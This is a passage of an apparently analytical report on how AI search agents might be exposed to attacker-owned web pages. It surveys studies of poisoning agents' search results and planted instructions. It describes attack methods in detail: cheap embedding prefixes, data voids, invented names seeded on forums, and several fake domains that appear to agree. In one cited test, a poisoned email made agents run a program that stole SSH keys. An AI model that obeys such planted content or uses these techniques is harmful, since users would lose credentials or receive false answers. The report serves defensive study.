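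Five destinations accounted for 43% of tasks: Google Docs, email services (counted as one), LinkedIn, YouTube and Amazon. Sixteen destinations accounted for 64%, and no other site had more than 1%. Tasks were far more concentrated than the search results in the donated conversations, where ten domains supplied a fifth to a third.

Much of the difference comes from what Yang and colleagues counted. They included a task only if the agent took control of the browser or acted through a connected application such as a calendar. This left out tasks in which the agent only searched the web and answered a question, which is where most unfamiliar pages would turn up. They also dropped the rare tasks that set off more than one browser-control or application call, so that each task would show a single clear intention. As a result, the study provides very little evidence about sites an agent reaches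 by following a link.

It is also unclear how often the agent chose the site. Someone who asks Comet to tidy their inbox has already chosen the email service, and probably has it open. For tasks like that, the concentration shows where people keep their documents and messages. The concentration is weak evidence that search leads agents to safe sites, because the agents may not have searched.

The concentration varied widely by type of task. The five most common sites accounted for 97% of music tasks and 96% of professional networking tasks, nearly all of which went to LinkedIn. They accounted for only 35% of tasks in shopping for services, 37% in project management and 28% in account management. No single site dominates the search for a plumber or a removal firm the way LinkedIn dominates networking, so an agent looking for one is more likely to end up on a small company's website.

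More recent figures come from HUMAN, a security company whose software identifies automated visitors to its customers' websites. According to its monthly report, *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026), 46% of the agent traffic it observed in August 2026 went to online shops, 36.2% to media sites and 16.3% to travel sites. These three industries together received 98.5% of the traffic, compared with 98.6% in June and 98% in April. About 80% of the activity in August was on pages for browsing products, reading articles or searching, and 2.1% was on checkout and payment pages.

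HUMAN can count an agent's visit only on a site that runs its software, so its figures show how agents divide their visits among its customers. Businesses that pay for protection from bots are usually established ones, and someone running a fake shop would not install the software. The figures therefore cannot show how often agents reach attacker-owned pages.

HUMAN's industry shares seem to depend partly on which websites it protects. Comet was the largest single source of agent traffic in HUMAN's August figures, at 40.7%. But in Perplexity's data from the previous year, shopping made up 10% of Comet's tasks, and productivity work such as documents and email made up 36%. People may have changed how they use Comet, and HUMAN counts traffic where Perplexity counted tasks, but the simplest explanation is that HUMAN protects many shops and few email services. The industry shares can also change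 sharply from month to month. Education sites received 96.8% less agent traffic in April 2026 than in March, which looks more like a change at one or two customers than in what people ask agents to do.

The behaviour of acting agents is also changing too quickly for a 2025 study to be conclusive. HUMAN's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) found that traffic from agents and agentic browsers grew 7,851% year on year, though from a tiny base. According to PPC Land's *AI agents are now buying things and fraud looks identical*, agents still made up only 1.7% of the AI-driven traffic in HUMAN's data by December 2025, while crawlers collecting training data made up 74%.

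This is thin evidence about which sites agents open. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, also describes the evidence on where agents operate as limited, and cites the Comet study. Stein instead catalogued 177,436 publicly available tools that developers can connect to agents. Using downloads as a proxy for use, the share of use going to tools that let an agent change something, such as a file or a web form, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. General-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the increase. The data can't show which sites those agents visit, but they suggest that more agents can visit any site.

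The most helpful data would be a log of every page an agent opened on real users' tasks, noting whether it got there by a search, a link or an address it already had. Neither Perplexity's study nor HUMAN's reports include one. Such logs would be sensitive because they would record people's private errands, but Amani and colleagues have shown that hundreds of people will donate records of the same kind.

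### One place in a long list

An attacker may need only one place in the long list of search results an agent receives, even if the results are good on average. Ten domains account for 21.3% of results, so about 34 of the 43 addresses in ChatGPT's average list come from other domains.

Suppose 99% of returned addresses belong to established sites and 1% belong to sites so new or obscure that an attacker could plausibly own one. Premise 1 would be true by any reasonable reading of "mostly". If the addresses were independent, the chance of at least one obscure site in the list would be about 16% for Claude's average of 17 addresses (1 − 0.99^17) and about 35% for ChatGPT's 43. These are not reach rates, because nearly all of those obscure sites would be harmless. But an agent could be shown almost entirely established sites and still meet an obscure one in about a third of its search tasks.

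Unknown sites tend to appear together in search results rather than independently, which favours the attacker. A search for a famous product returns only well-known sites, while a search for an unusual part or a small town's planning rules might return several unknown ones. Averages over all queries combine both kinds of search, but an attacker can target the second kind, as the older campaigns against people did by choosing phrases that few pages matched.

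Agents seem to produce more queries of that kind. Amani and colleagues found that agents shorten what the user wrote. Nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, and almost all the resulting queries had fewer than 10 to 15. Those queries are still much longer than the two to four words that people typically type. When an agent searches in several rounds, the later queries also tend to add a date, a place or a name. An agent might begin with "accounting software" and finish with "accounting software Irish sole trader VAT 2026" (an invented example). Each added word removes pages that don't match, and the big general sites are often among the first removed.

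Some of the new words come from earlier results, particularly on Grok. A page that appears in the first round can therefore influence what the agent searches for in the second, even if the agent never cites it.

Other features of agent search work against an attacker. Search tools for agents return between 5 and 14 addresses per query, so an agent never sees a page in 60th place, which a patient person might still find. Agents' long queries are also harder to predict than a two-word search that thousands of people may type, because an agent bases its query partly on the user's earlier conversation, which the attacker can't see. If an attacker builds a page around one exact phrase, it might be a long time before an agent searches for it.

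How much these obstacles protect agents depends on which sites appear in the results when a query is narrow and no well-known site answers it. The most direct evidence on premise 1 would be the share of newly registered domains among those results, which can't be derived from a top-ten share or from a median rank that leaves out unranked sites. Until someone measures it, premise 1 is best supported for popular subjects and for tasks that people do on a few large platforms. It is weakest for tasks like hiring a local tradesman or finding obscure software, where the user has no site in mind and relies on the agent to choose one.

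## Getting an attacker's page into an agent's search results

Premise 2 is that attackers, with the resources they have, can seldom get a new page of their own into the results an agent receives. How hard this is depends on how the search tool picks pages. Some tools only compare the query with stored text. Others rely on a web search engine, which also checks who links to a page and whether the site looks like spam. Tools that only compare text are much easier to manipulate, and attacks on them have the highest success rates in the research.

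### Similarity retrieval and web ranking

Systems that search a fixed collection, such as a company's documents or an email archive, often use an embedding model, which turns a piece of text into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers called an embedding. Texts with related meanings get similar embeddings. The system computes an embedding for every document in advance. When a query arrives, it computes the query's embedding and returns the documents whose embeddings are closest.

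The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings when we treat them as arrows:

sim(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Here *u* · *v* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results, and ‖*u*‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the result is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, so the two texts would count as very similar. If the tool returns five documents, they include an attacker's text if at most four others score higher.

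This formula does not depend on who wrote the text, how old the site is or whether anyone links to it. Neither does BM25, an older method that scores a document by the words it shares with the query and gives more weight to rare words.

Web ranking adds defences based on links, reputation and spam removal, which hindered new domains in the older campaigns. These defences help an agent that uses a web search engine only if the engine applies them to the results it gives agents, and Google seems to use a lighter process for at least some of those results. A September 2025 US court opinion, quoted by Search Engine Journal, describes FastSearch, a system that supplies Gemini with web results. FastSearch is faster than Google's full search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower quality. It relies on signals from RankEmbed, which PPC Land describes as a model that compares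 embeddings of queries and pages.

Google may consider fewer signals when it searches for Gemini, as some people in the search trade concluded, but the quoted passage doesn't establish that links and reputation play no part. Search Engine Roundtable found references to PageRank, page quality and a spam score in the court documents, and warned that the documents may not describe how Google works today. In 2026, Search Engine Journal reported Google's clarification that its spam policies cover AI-generated answers. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Gemini and Google's AI Overviews were significantly less likely than ordinary Google Search to retrieve content from popular sites. That could be because they give reputation less weight, but there are other possible explanations.

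### Text written to be retrieved

In January 2026, Chang and colleagues published a test of how easily hostile text gets through similarity retrieval. They took 11 public document collections, ranging in size from about 26,000 documents to 8.8 million, and picked 100 queries for each. For each query, they added one hostile text to the collection and checked whether it appeared in the top five results.

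Hostile text that Chang and colleagues had not adapted to the query never appeared in the results. This is weak evidence of safety, because the text was a bare instruction to ignore all other information and answer "Yes", which has nothing to do with any of the queries. A real attacker would at least write about the right subject. Putting the query itself at the start of the text worked much better but was unreliable, with a success rate of only about 20% on one collection of arguments.

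The paper's own method divides the text into the attacker's instruction and a short prefix whose only purpose is to move the embedding of the whole text closer to that of the query. A program finds the prefix by scoring many candidates with the embedding model, which requires only the paid access that any developer can buy.

Prefixes of five to ten tokens (words or pieces of words) got the text into the top five almost every time on seven of the collections. On two harder collections, MS MARCO and ArguAna, prefixes of around 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time. On a collection of financial questions, the method succeeded close to 100% of the time with each of eight embedding models, including commercial ones from OpenAI and Voyage AI. Finding a prefix cost as little as $0.21 per target query, and $0.76 with the most expensive model.

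Dividing the text this way lets an attacker choose the instruction that hijacks best and attach a prefix that gets it found, at least where retrieval depends only on similarity. A prefix built for one instruction also raised other instructions' similarity to the query, from about −0.1 to as much as 0.76.

Chang and colleagues then tested whole systems on the Enron emails, a public archive of real business correspondence. When several GPT-4o agents worked together, one poisoned email led them to run a program that stole the user's SSH keys (credentials for logging in to other computers) in 80% of runs. A single GPT-4o agent ran the program in only 2% to 4% of cases. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these rates are out of date, but the retrieval result doesn't depend on which model reads the text.

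The size of a collection had no visible effect on whether the attack worked. Competition from legitimate documents mattered more. Chang and colleagues measured it by the similarity score of the fifth-best legitimate document, which is roughly the score the attacker has to beat. That score averaged 0.64 on a medical collection where the attack always worked. On MS MARCO, it averaged 0.75 for the queries where the attack worked and reached 0.82 where it failed. The attack is easier when few good documents answer the query, as in the older search poisoning campaigns.

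These results come from conditions that favour the attacker. The hostile text was already in the collection, whereas a website owner first has to get a page indexed. The attacker also knew the target query in advance. The systems searched using embeddings alone, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that adding a keyword search or a second model to re-rank the results might weaken the attack. The attacker also had to know, or guess well, which embedding model the system used. Prefixes built with a small Qwen model worked for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model, although prefixes built with OpenAI's model worked for an average of 74% of queries across the models tested.

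The price of $0.21 therefore covers only the computation. It would be a realistic price for attacking a shared mailbox or a company wiki, where any document the attacker adds becomes part of the searched collection. To attack through a web page, the attacker also needs a domain, a place in the search engine's index and whatever reputation the engine requires, none of which the experiment required.

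### From inserting a document to letting a search find it

Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* shows how much the success rate falls when the agent has to find the attacker's document by searching. The researchers planted documents that contained false answers rather than hostile instructions. They took their questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark whose questions require several searches to track down one person, work or event. The agents used BM25 to search the fixed collection of documents in BrowseComp-Plus, a version of that benchmark. They ran on two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B.

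For each of 641 questions, the researchers took a wrong answer from another model and had gpt-oss-120B write an authoritative-sounding document supporting it. They first inserted this document directly into the agent's search results. The agent then gave exactly the planted answer about 80% of the time, and it made little difference whether the document appeared in the first search or the fifth. Accuracy fell from above 20% to nearly zero.

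They then added the planted documents to a collection of more than 100,000 clean ones and left the agent to find them. With one planted document per question, written to match its every detail, the 120B agent gave the planted answer 22.9% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 21.9% to 9.0%.

The last test assumed an attacker who knows less about what users will ask. The researchers split each question into three facts and wrote a document for each, so that no document matched the whole question. The success rate for the 120B agent fell only slightly, to 18.5%.

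If the agent accepted the planted documents as often when it found them itself, the fall from 80% to 22.9% would mean that its searches returned the planted document for about 29% of questions (0.229 / 0.8). This estimate is rough because an agent that searches for itself may already have found better evidence when it reaches the planted document. Still, the fall suggests that tests that insert the document by hand can overstate the end-to-end rate several times over, even when the search method ignores reputation.

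The estimate is still too high for the open web. The less specific documents were written from the facts in the questions, so even the less informed attacker knew much of what the agent would look for. BrowseComp questions are also deliberately obscure, so the attacker's page has little competition. BM25 cannot penalise a new or disreputable source, so this experiment, like that of Chang and colleagues, tests only whether the text matches the query.

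### Tests on live search engines

An early test on a live search engine is often taken as evidence that attackers can promote their own pages to AI systems. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) set up 50 pages for made-up cameras, books and news stories on a domain they controlled. They asked Bing Copilot, Microsoft's AI search engine at the time, to recommend a camera from a list that included real and made-up ones. Without an attack, Copilot recommended the fake camera 34.0% of the time. When they hid an instruction on its page, the rate rose to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for cameras from established brands.

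The prompts, however, named the attacker's site by listing each fake product with an instruction to look for it on the researchers' domain. Nestaas and colleagues explain that their pages ranked too low to appear for general queries, such as one for the best book to buy, and that raising the ranking was outside the scope of their work. They acknowledge that real users are unlikely to phrase a request this way. The test therefore measured the hijack rate on an early-2024 search engine when the researchers' prompts directed it to the attacker's pages.

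Nestaas and colleagues ran one test without naming a site. They put an instruction in a footnote on their laboratory's GitHub page and asked several AI search engines about the laboratory, and the answers followed the instruction. But they note in the 2025 version of their paper that this page was already among the top five results for a search on the laboratory's domain name. The test showed that a page which already ranks can influence an answer, which is not evidence against premise 2. If anything, the low ranking of their 50 new pages supports the premise, though they did not try to promote those pages.

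A more recent study, *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026), did test whether new pages can get into results on the live web. It focused on data voids, which are search terms for which little or no reliable content exists. The researchers made up 56 harmless falsehoods, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were always red, and published one page about each. Some of the falsehoods used invented terms, and others used obsolete terms or unusual names for familiar things. After 25 days, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions containing these terms or claims.

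An answer counted as a success if it used the page's content, cited the page or listed it as a source. Of the 504 answers, 31% were successes, but the rate depended heavily on where the page was.

| Where the page was published | Gemini 3 Flash | ChatGPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domain more than six years old, with links from other sites | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| A new GitHub Pages site, submitted to Google by hand | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
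| A new GitHub Pages site, not submitted | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The result in the bottom row probably reflects a lack of indexing rather than low ranking. Nobody had submitted these pages to a search engine or linked to them, so crawlers may never have found them. But this obstacle gives premise 2 little support, because submitting a page to Google is free, and Google indexed the submitted pages within two days.

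The difference between the top two rows is better evidence that an established domain helps. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers assigned different topics to each kind of site, and the old domain also differed from the new ones in its links, hosting and indexing. ChatGPT did not favour the old domain, but Gemini favoured it strongly, so whatever Google uses to supply Gemini seems to have considered a site's standing in this test.

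Sites on GitHub Pages usually have free subdomains, so most of these new pages are not strictly attacker-owned. A domain registered for an attack might do better or worse. An attacker could own a domain like the old one by buying one or re-registering one that has expired, but Guerra and colleagues point out that such domains are scarcer and more expensive.

The 29% figure for a submitted new page is probably too low as a measure of reach, since a model may read a page and leave it out of the answer. It is still high for a page with no history, and the entire study cost $1,080. The pages had so little competition that they did not need a reputation. They also contained no hostile instructions, which a search engine's spam filters might have caught.

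### Someone has to search for it

An attacker can easily rank first for a name they have just invented, because no other page mentions it, but nobody is searching for that name. Guerra and colleagues assumed that someone had already persuaded the user to ask about the term, and every question they tested contained the attacker's term or claim. They did not test broad questions, such as which supplements are safe for children.

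The share of tasks in which an agent receives a given page equals the share that lead it to search for the page's topic, multiplied by the chance that the search returns the page. Suppose one task in a million leads an agent to search for an obscure topic, and the search returns the attacker's page 29% of the time. Across 10 million tasks a day, agents would receive the page about three times. An attacker with 1,000 such pages, each on a different but equally popular topic, would reach about 2,900 tasks a day. Pages about invented names would reach no tasks if nobody looked those names up, even if the attacker made a million of them.

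AI search engines mention a legitimate company far more often when the prompt contains its name. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity mentioned a brand 94% to 98% of the time when the prompt included its name, but 19% to 24% of the time when the prompt only described the kind of product. For small brands, prompts without the name led to a mention 7% to 10% of the time.

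Sharma (2026), in *The Discovery Gap*, found a similar gap for 112 new products that had done well on Product Hunt, a site where companies launch products. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, mentioned a product in 94.3% of answers to questions that named it but in only 8.29% of answers to questions about its category. The 94.3% means little, because Sharma counted any answer that contained the product's name, even if it only repeated the question. An OpenAI model with no web access scored 99.4% on the same test, although its training data can hardly have included most of these products. The 8.29% is more informative, because Sonar rarely mentioned these products even though they had publicity, users and links from other sites.

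Both studies count mentions in answers, so they can miss cases where an agent receives a company's page without mentioning the company. They still suggest that a new page seldom does well on a broad commercial question, where premise 2 is most convincing. Sharma also found that products appeared more often when more sites linked to them, but found no benefit from writing a site in the style recommended for AI search engines. In the data voids, Guerra and colleagues also found no significant effect from adding features such as statistics and citations to a page. An attacker probably can't make up for a site's lack of standing by rewriting its pages.

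To get around this, an attacker needs a query that agents actually send and few pages answer. Error messages are one plausible source. When a program fails, a coding agent may search for the exact text of the message, which is much the same for everyone with the same fault. The query is therefore long and rare but also predictable, unlike most ordinary questions. An attacker could look for a real message that has no good answer online. For widely used software, though, the developers' documentation and forums will often have an answer, and the retrieval studies described here did not test error messages.

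Attackers may also be able to exploit names that models invent. A model may refer to a software package, product or organisation that doesn't exist, and an agent may then search for it. If many agents make the same mistake, an attacker who discovers the name can publish the only page about it, but an attacker can't prepare a page for a name that a model makes up only once.

An attacker can also prompt searches for the name by mentioning it where people and agents already look. Guerra and colleagues give the example of someone who claims on a parents' forum that an invented supplement called Ulvexa helped their child and urges others to look it up. A person has to read the post, remember the name and decide to ask about it, but an agent could do all this in one task. It might read the thread while researching supplements, notice a product it doesn't recognise and search for the name to check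 the claim. The search would return the attacker's site, perhaps with no other results to contradict it.

An attacker can avoid the difficulty of ranking for a broad question by posting an invented name on a forum that already ranks for that question. An agent that reads the post may then search for the name, for which the attacker's site easily ranks. Agents are known to take words for later searches from earlier results, so this second search is plausible, but how often an agent would make it is unknown. The attacker also needs the post to survive moderation and to be in a thread that agents read.

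The mention could also be in the assistant's memory. Search Engine Journal reports that by February 2026, Microsoft's security team had found more than 50 attempts by 31 companies over 60 days to plant recommendations in AI assistants. Some used a "Summarize with AI" button that also told the assistant to remember a company as a trusted source. These companies were promoting themselves, and the count covers attempts rather than successes. But a name stored this way could turn up in searches weeks later, when the user asks a general question.

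News events create demand for information without any effort from the attacker. Guerra and colleagues tested five kinds of data void, and claims attached to recent events had the highest odds of success. But they collected the answers 25 days after publishing, so their results provide little evidence about the first hours after an event, when reliable pages are scarcest. Their questions also contained the false claim. The one page tied to a heavily covered story, the Epstein files, succeeded in only 11.1% of answers. That is consistent with competition protecting agents, but a single page is weak evidence.

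### How longer queries change the odds

The experiments suggest that an attacker doesn't have to guess the exact words of an agent's long query, so the difficulty of predicting those words protects agents less than it might seem to.

Chang and colleagues paraphrased their target queries, and on most collections the success rate of prefixes built for the original wording fell by less than ten percentage points. Building the prefix for several paraphrases at once eliminated the loss. In the email tests, agents often rewrote the user's question before searching. In one task, a hostile email that repeated the original question then reached the top five only 56% of the time, while the optimised prefix still succeeded every time. In Salesforce's experiments, documents that matched only part of a question did nearly as well as documents that matched all of it.

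Adding words to a search query can help the attacker if the words come from the attacker's page. When Guerra and colleagues added two phrases from the planted page to each neutral question, the success rate across the three models rose from 31% to 39%. An agent would be doing something similar if it used wording from a planted forum post in its next search.

But the attacker still has to choose the right topic. All of these experiments started from a query, question or claim that the attacker knew, and varied the wording around it. A page about accounting rules for Irish sole traders may appear for many versions of that question, but it won't appear for an agent looking for a dentist. The attacker can cover more topics by publishing more pages, which language models have made very cheap to write. Getting large numbers of pages indexed is harder. Guerra and colleagues had only 21 pages to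 submit by hand, and still had to spread them over three sites to stay within Google's limits.

Premise 2 is therefore plausible for broad questions that many established sites answer, because even successful new products seldom appear in the results. It is much weaker for narrow questions with few good answers, because a new page can get into those results for very little money. The agent is then protected mostly because the attacker doesn't know which narrow questions agents will ask, but an attacker can use error messages and planted names to find out or decide those questions in advance.

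## Whether agents use a bad result once it is listed

Premise 3 is that an agent passes over an attacker's page when a search lists it. Once the page is listed, the agent may open it, rely on its claims in an answer, or obey an instruction written in it.

When a search tool loads every result into the model's context, as Anthropic's basic search does, the agent can reject a page only by ignoring text it has already read. This protects the agent less than leaving the page unopened, because the hostile text can already influence the model.

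In all the attack experiments below, the researchers supplied the bad result themselves. The experiments therefore measure what agents do once a bad result is listed, not how often one gets listed. Their success rates are hijack rates, or close to them, rather than end-to-end rates.

### Opening a page and taking its answer

In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked separately at whether agents open a bad result and whether they rely on it. They gave search agents benchmark questions and planted pages that truthfully answered a slightly different question. An agent that needs the official Best Picture winner, for example, might find a page about the film initially announced as the winner. They mixed the planted pages with real Google results and sorted them all by similarity to the agent's query.

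They then examined one run for each of 100 questions from XBench, a set of hard search questions. Snippets from the planted pages appeared in every run. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model built for research tasks, opened at least one planted page in 74 of the runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2. Whether an agent opens a listed page therefore depends heavily on the model.

Gemini left the page unopened, but over three runs of each question it still gave the planted answer 7.7% of the time, compared with 27.0% for Tongyi. Some of Gemini's wrong answers may have matched the planted one by chance, but it probably took others straight from the snippets.

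Across three models and four benchmarks, the planted pages lowered accuracy by an average of 5.9 percentage points. Tongyi's accuracy on XBench fell the most, from 69.3% to 52.0%. Gemini's accuracy on another benchmark rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case Gemini used the neighbouring answer as a clue to the right one.

An attacker could use this weakness without publishing anything false. A seller might put up an accurate page for a product that meets all but one of the requirements in a common request, and hope the agent doesn't check. A filter for false claims would not catch the page.

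### One unreliable site among real results

Low-quality sites also appear in search results for fairly ordinary queries without any help from researchers. Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAFESEARCH*, had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 queries that different kinds of people might plausibly type, and collected up to ten Google results for each. GPT-4.1 judged 380 of the 8,933 results, or 4.3%, to be probable content farms, which are sites that publish large amounts of shallow, keyword-stuffed text to attract search traffic. At most 38% of the queries returned one. These figures don't measure how often agents reach attacker-owned sites, because the classification was tentative and most content farms want advertising money rather than control of an agent.

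For their main test, Dong and colleagues generated 300 cases, each with a harmless question and an unreliable website written by GPT-4.1-mini. There were 60 cases for each of five risks: advertising, biased answers, harmful advice, misinformation and prompt injection. The planted site appeared only in the agent's first search, as the last item in an otherwise real list of Google results, so an agent that searched again could find better evidence. The search tool supplied the text of every result, so the agents could not choose whether to open the site.

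The researchers ran 17 models, each in up to three agent designs. In the simplest, the software searches once for the user's exact question and gives the model the results. In the second, the model writes its own queries and can search up to three times. The third is a deep research system, which splits the question into parts, searches for each, and reviews what it has found before answering. For some of these models, the table gives the share of runs in which the planted site had its intended effect.

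| Model | One fixed search | Model runs its own searches | Deep research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1% | 58.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.8% | 4.6% | not tested |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5 | 18.4% | 5.0% | not tested |

These tests date from September and November 2025, and all the models are now old, but the differences between them are still informative. Every model in the table did better when it ran its own searches, probably because it could compare the planted site with more sources. Deep research is a more elaborate design, but it was not always safer. It helped the weaker models further, but GPT-5-mini did worse with it than with its own searches.

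The deep research system resisted prompt injection much better than misinformation. Prompt injection succeeded in 79.4% of runs when GPT-4.1-mini ran its own searches, but in only 9.4% with the deep research system. Misinformation succeeded in 90.6% and 77.2%, respectively. One possible reason is that the deep research system writes up its findings from each search before it composes the final answer. These write-ups may omit an injected instruction but include a false claim because it looks like a finding.

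These percentages are not the chance that a typical bad page will succeed, because Dong and colleagues kept a case only if the attack had already worked on Qwen3-8B and the bad outcome did not occur without the planted site. For prompt injection, only 6.8% of the 883 cases they generated passed this filter. The rates also depend heavily on the choice of cases. At GPT-5-mini's medium reasoning setting, advertising attacks succeeded 30.9% of the time in cases that had already worked on the model at its lowest setting, compared with 6.2% in cases that had worked only on Qwen3-8B. Real attackers can also try many pages and keep the ones that work, so the filtered rates may be a fair guide to how often such attackers succeed, but a poor one for attackers who don't test their pages.

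### Several sources that agree

An attacker who owns several domains can make a claim look widely accepted. In June 2026, *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues) tested how often agents would endorse an attacker's product or service. Each of 13 models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, once with clean results and six times with planted ones, for 4,004 cases in all. The planted sites had plausible but fictional addresses and replaced either the first result or the first three.

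Gemini 3 Flash endorsed the attacker's product in 31.4% of attacks, GPT-5.4-mini in 0.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. However, in 8 of Claude's 264 attack cases, the answer moved noticeably towards the attacker's claim without endorsing it.

The kind of attack mattered just as much. Hidden instructions addressed to the agent succeeded in 0.3% of cases, averaged over the models. A single page with false credentials succeeded in 14.2%, and three apparently independent pages that agreed succeeded in 24.8%. The most effective attack, at 37.2%, combined a fake authority, a review that cited it and a forum post that cited both. None of these last three attacks contained instructions for the agent. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden text worked in 2.3% of cases when it was written as an order and in 18.2% when the same message was written as a fact.

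Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted sources in tests of Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded 39% of the time with one source, 55% with two different sources that agreed, and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made almost no difference. The agents therefore seem to have treated the different pages as independent evidence, though one attacker had planted them all.

This makes the attacker's job easier once the pages are listed, but getting them listed is harder. Chen and colleagues assumed that the search engine would list the planted pages. If three pages each had an independent one in ten chance of being listed, all three would appear together in one of every 1,000 searches on average. On a narrow topic with few competing pages, each page would have a better chance, and if one was listed, the others would probably be more likely to be listed too.

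### Position in the list

Eye-tracking and click studies have long shown that people favour results near the top of a list. Agents may do so less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents and people chose songs from a randomly ordered list of 48. Most of the agents showed little preference for early positions, while people showed a stronger one. Choosing a song is very different from judging evidence, however, and tests closer to web search give mixed results.

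Xiao and Yu (2026) ran the most direct test in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built fictional worlds, each described in 19 to 29 short documents, so that no model could know the answers in advance. The first page of results always held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Xiao and Yu changed only the order of the right-answer and wrong-answer documents. Agents saw nine-word snippets and had three tool calls in total for searching and opening documents.

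Putting the wrong document first made agents give the wrong answer more often. The increase was clear for nine of the ten models and ranged from 7.6 to 66 percentage points. It was 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

The order of the documents affected the models differently. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 failed mostly because it didn't open the right one. It did so in only 58 of 200 trials, but never gave the wrong answer in those 58. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 trials but often didn't accept it, and gave the wrong answer in 69% of them.

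The other experiments fit this pattern, since they supplied page text along with the results. Dong and colleagues found that their planted sites succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini in 94.6% of runs when listed first, 90.1% in the middle and 90.5% last. Chen and colleagues tested three planted sources on Gemini 3 Flash and measured success rates of 77.3% at the top, 63.6% in the middle and 76.7% at the bottom. They found no significant effect of rank, but their 44 questions were too few to rule out a modest one.

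Rank therefore seems to matter most when an agent can open only a few results and has to choose them by title and snippet. Ranking tenth is little disadvantage to an attacker if a tool loads all ten results into the context.

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) reports a more dramatic result that is often cited, but it can't settle whether position matters. It placed one false article at the top of the first search in an invented web of 15,476 articles. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, while that of a small group of people using the same search tool fell only from 98% to 93%. Shah and Ozgur suspect that the top position caused the drop, but they tested no other position. The article was also written specifically to contradict the right answer, and it might have lowered accuracy just as much in fifth place. All six models they tested were from OpenAI and are no longer current.

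### The name of the site

Agents also respond to who published a result. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 4,822 requests to find products, places to stay or academic papers through live web search. They compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared once in every position.

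Every model favoured some sites over others, and mostly the same ones. All 12 preferred Walmart, but only two preferred Target. Ten preferred Booking.com, while six avoided Expedia. Fame alone can't explain these choices, because all four sites are well known.

The preference often outweighed the quality of the item. When an item from a preferred site met one fewer requirement than an item from an avoided site, and the agent chose just one of the two, it chose the worse item 68% of the time. When the worse item came from the avoided site instead, the agent chose it 2% of the time. Agents also selected the same title and content more often when it carried a preferred site's name.

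This could work against an attacker with an unknown domain, and it fits the earlier finding that agents tend to cite the more popular sites they receive. But the evidence is indirect, because Song and colleagues could only rate sites that appeared often enough to compare, and a new domain would not. The fictional sites in the endorsement tests had no reputation, yet a single one with false credentials persuaded Gemini 3 Flash in 27.3% of cases, so an unfamiliar name may count against a page without always stopping an agent from relying on it.

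Some models explicitly consider credibility. Dong and colleagues examined summaries of GPT-5-mini's reasoning and found that the attack succeeded in 15% of runs in which the model discussed its sources' credibility, and in 35% of runs in which it didn't. The discussion may have protected the model, or less convincing sites may have prompted the discussion.

### Warnings, filters and further searches

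In Dong and colleagues' tests, reminding agents that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini screen the search results first worked better, catching 44.2% of the planted sites and cutting the attacks' success rate roughly in half. GPT-4.1-mini was itself one of the models that the sites misled most easily when it was answering questions, even though it could recognise many of them when screening was its only task.

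Chen and colleagues tried a longer prompt, based on guidance from the security organisation OWASP. It told agents to examine their sources, look for two or three independent ones before accepting a claim, and treat all web content as potentially hostile. The attack's success rate fell from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7. The gains may have been limited partly because an attacker with three domains can supply sources that look independent.

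A more specific instruction also partly helped in the *Lazy Grounding* tests. Zhang and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to keep the exact question in view and to state what each piece of evidence supported before using it. The model then gave the planted answer in 14.3% of runs, down from 20.7%.

Agents may not search further after finding an attacker's page, though doing so should also help, since they would usually find pages that contradict it. In Shah and Ozgur's tests, GPT-5 could use its tools for up to 100 rounds but averaged only 6.61 calls with the false article present and 6.45 without it. An agent that starts from a false belief may also search in a way that misses the correction. When Xiao and Yu had the user suggest a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 points, and evidence against the suggestion appeared in its results much less often. Opus 5 lost no accuracy. The false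 belief in that test came from the user, and an agent might treat a claim from a web page with more suspicion.

### Subjects the model knows little about

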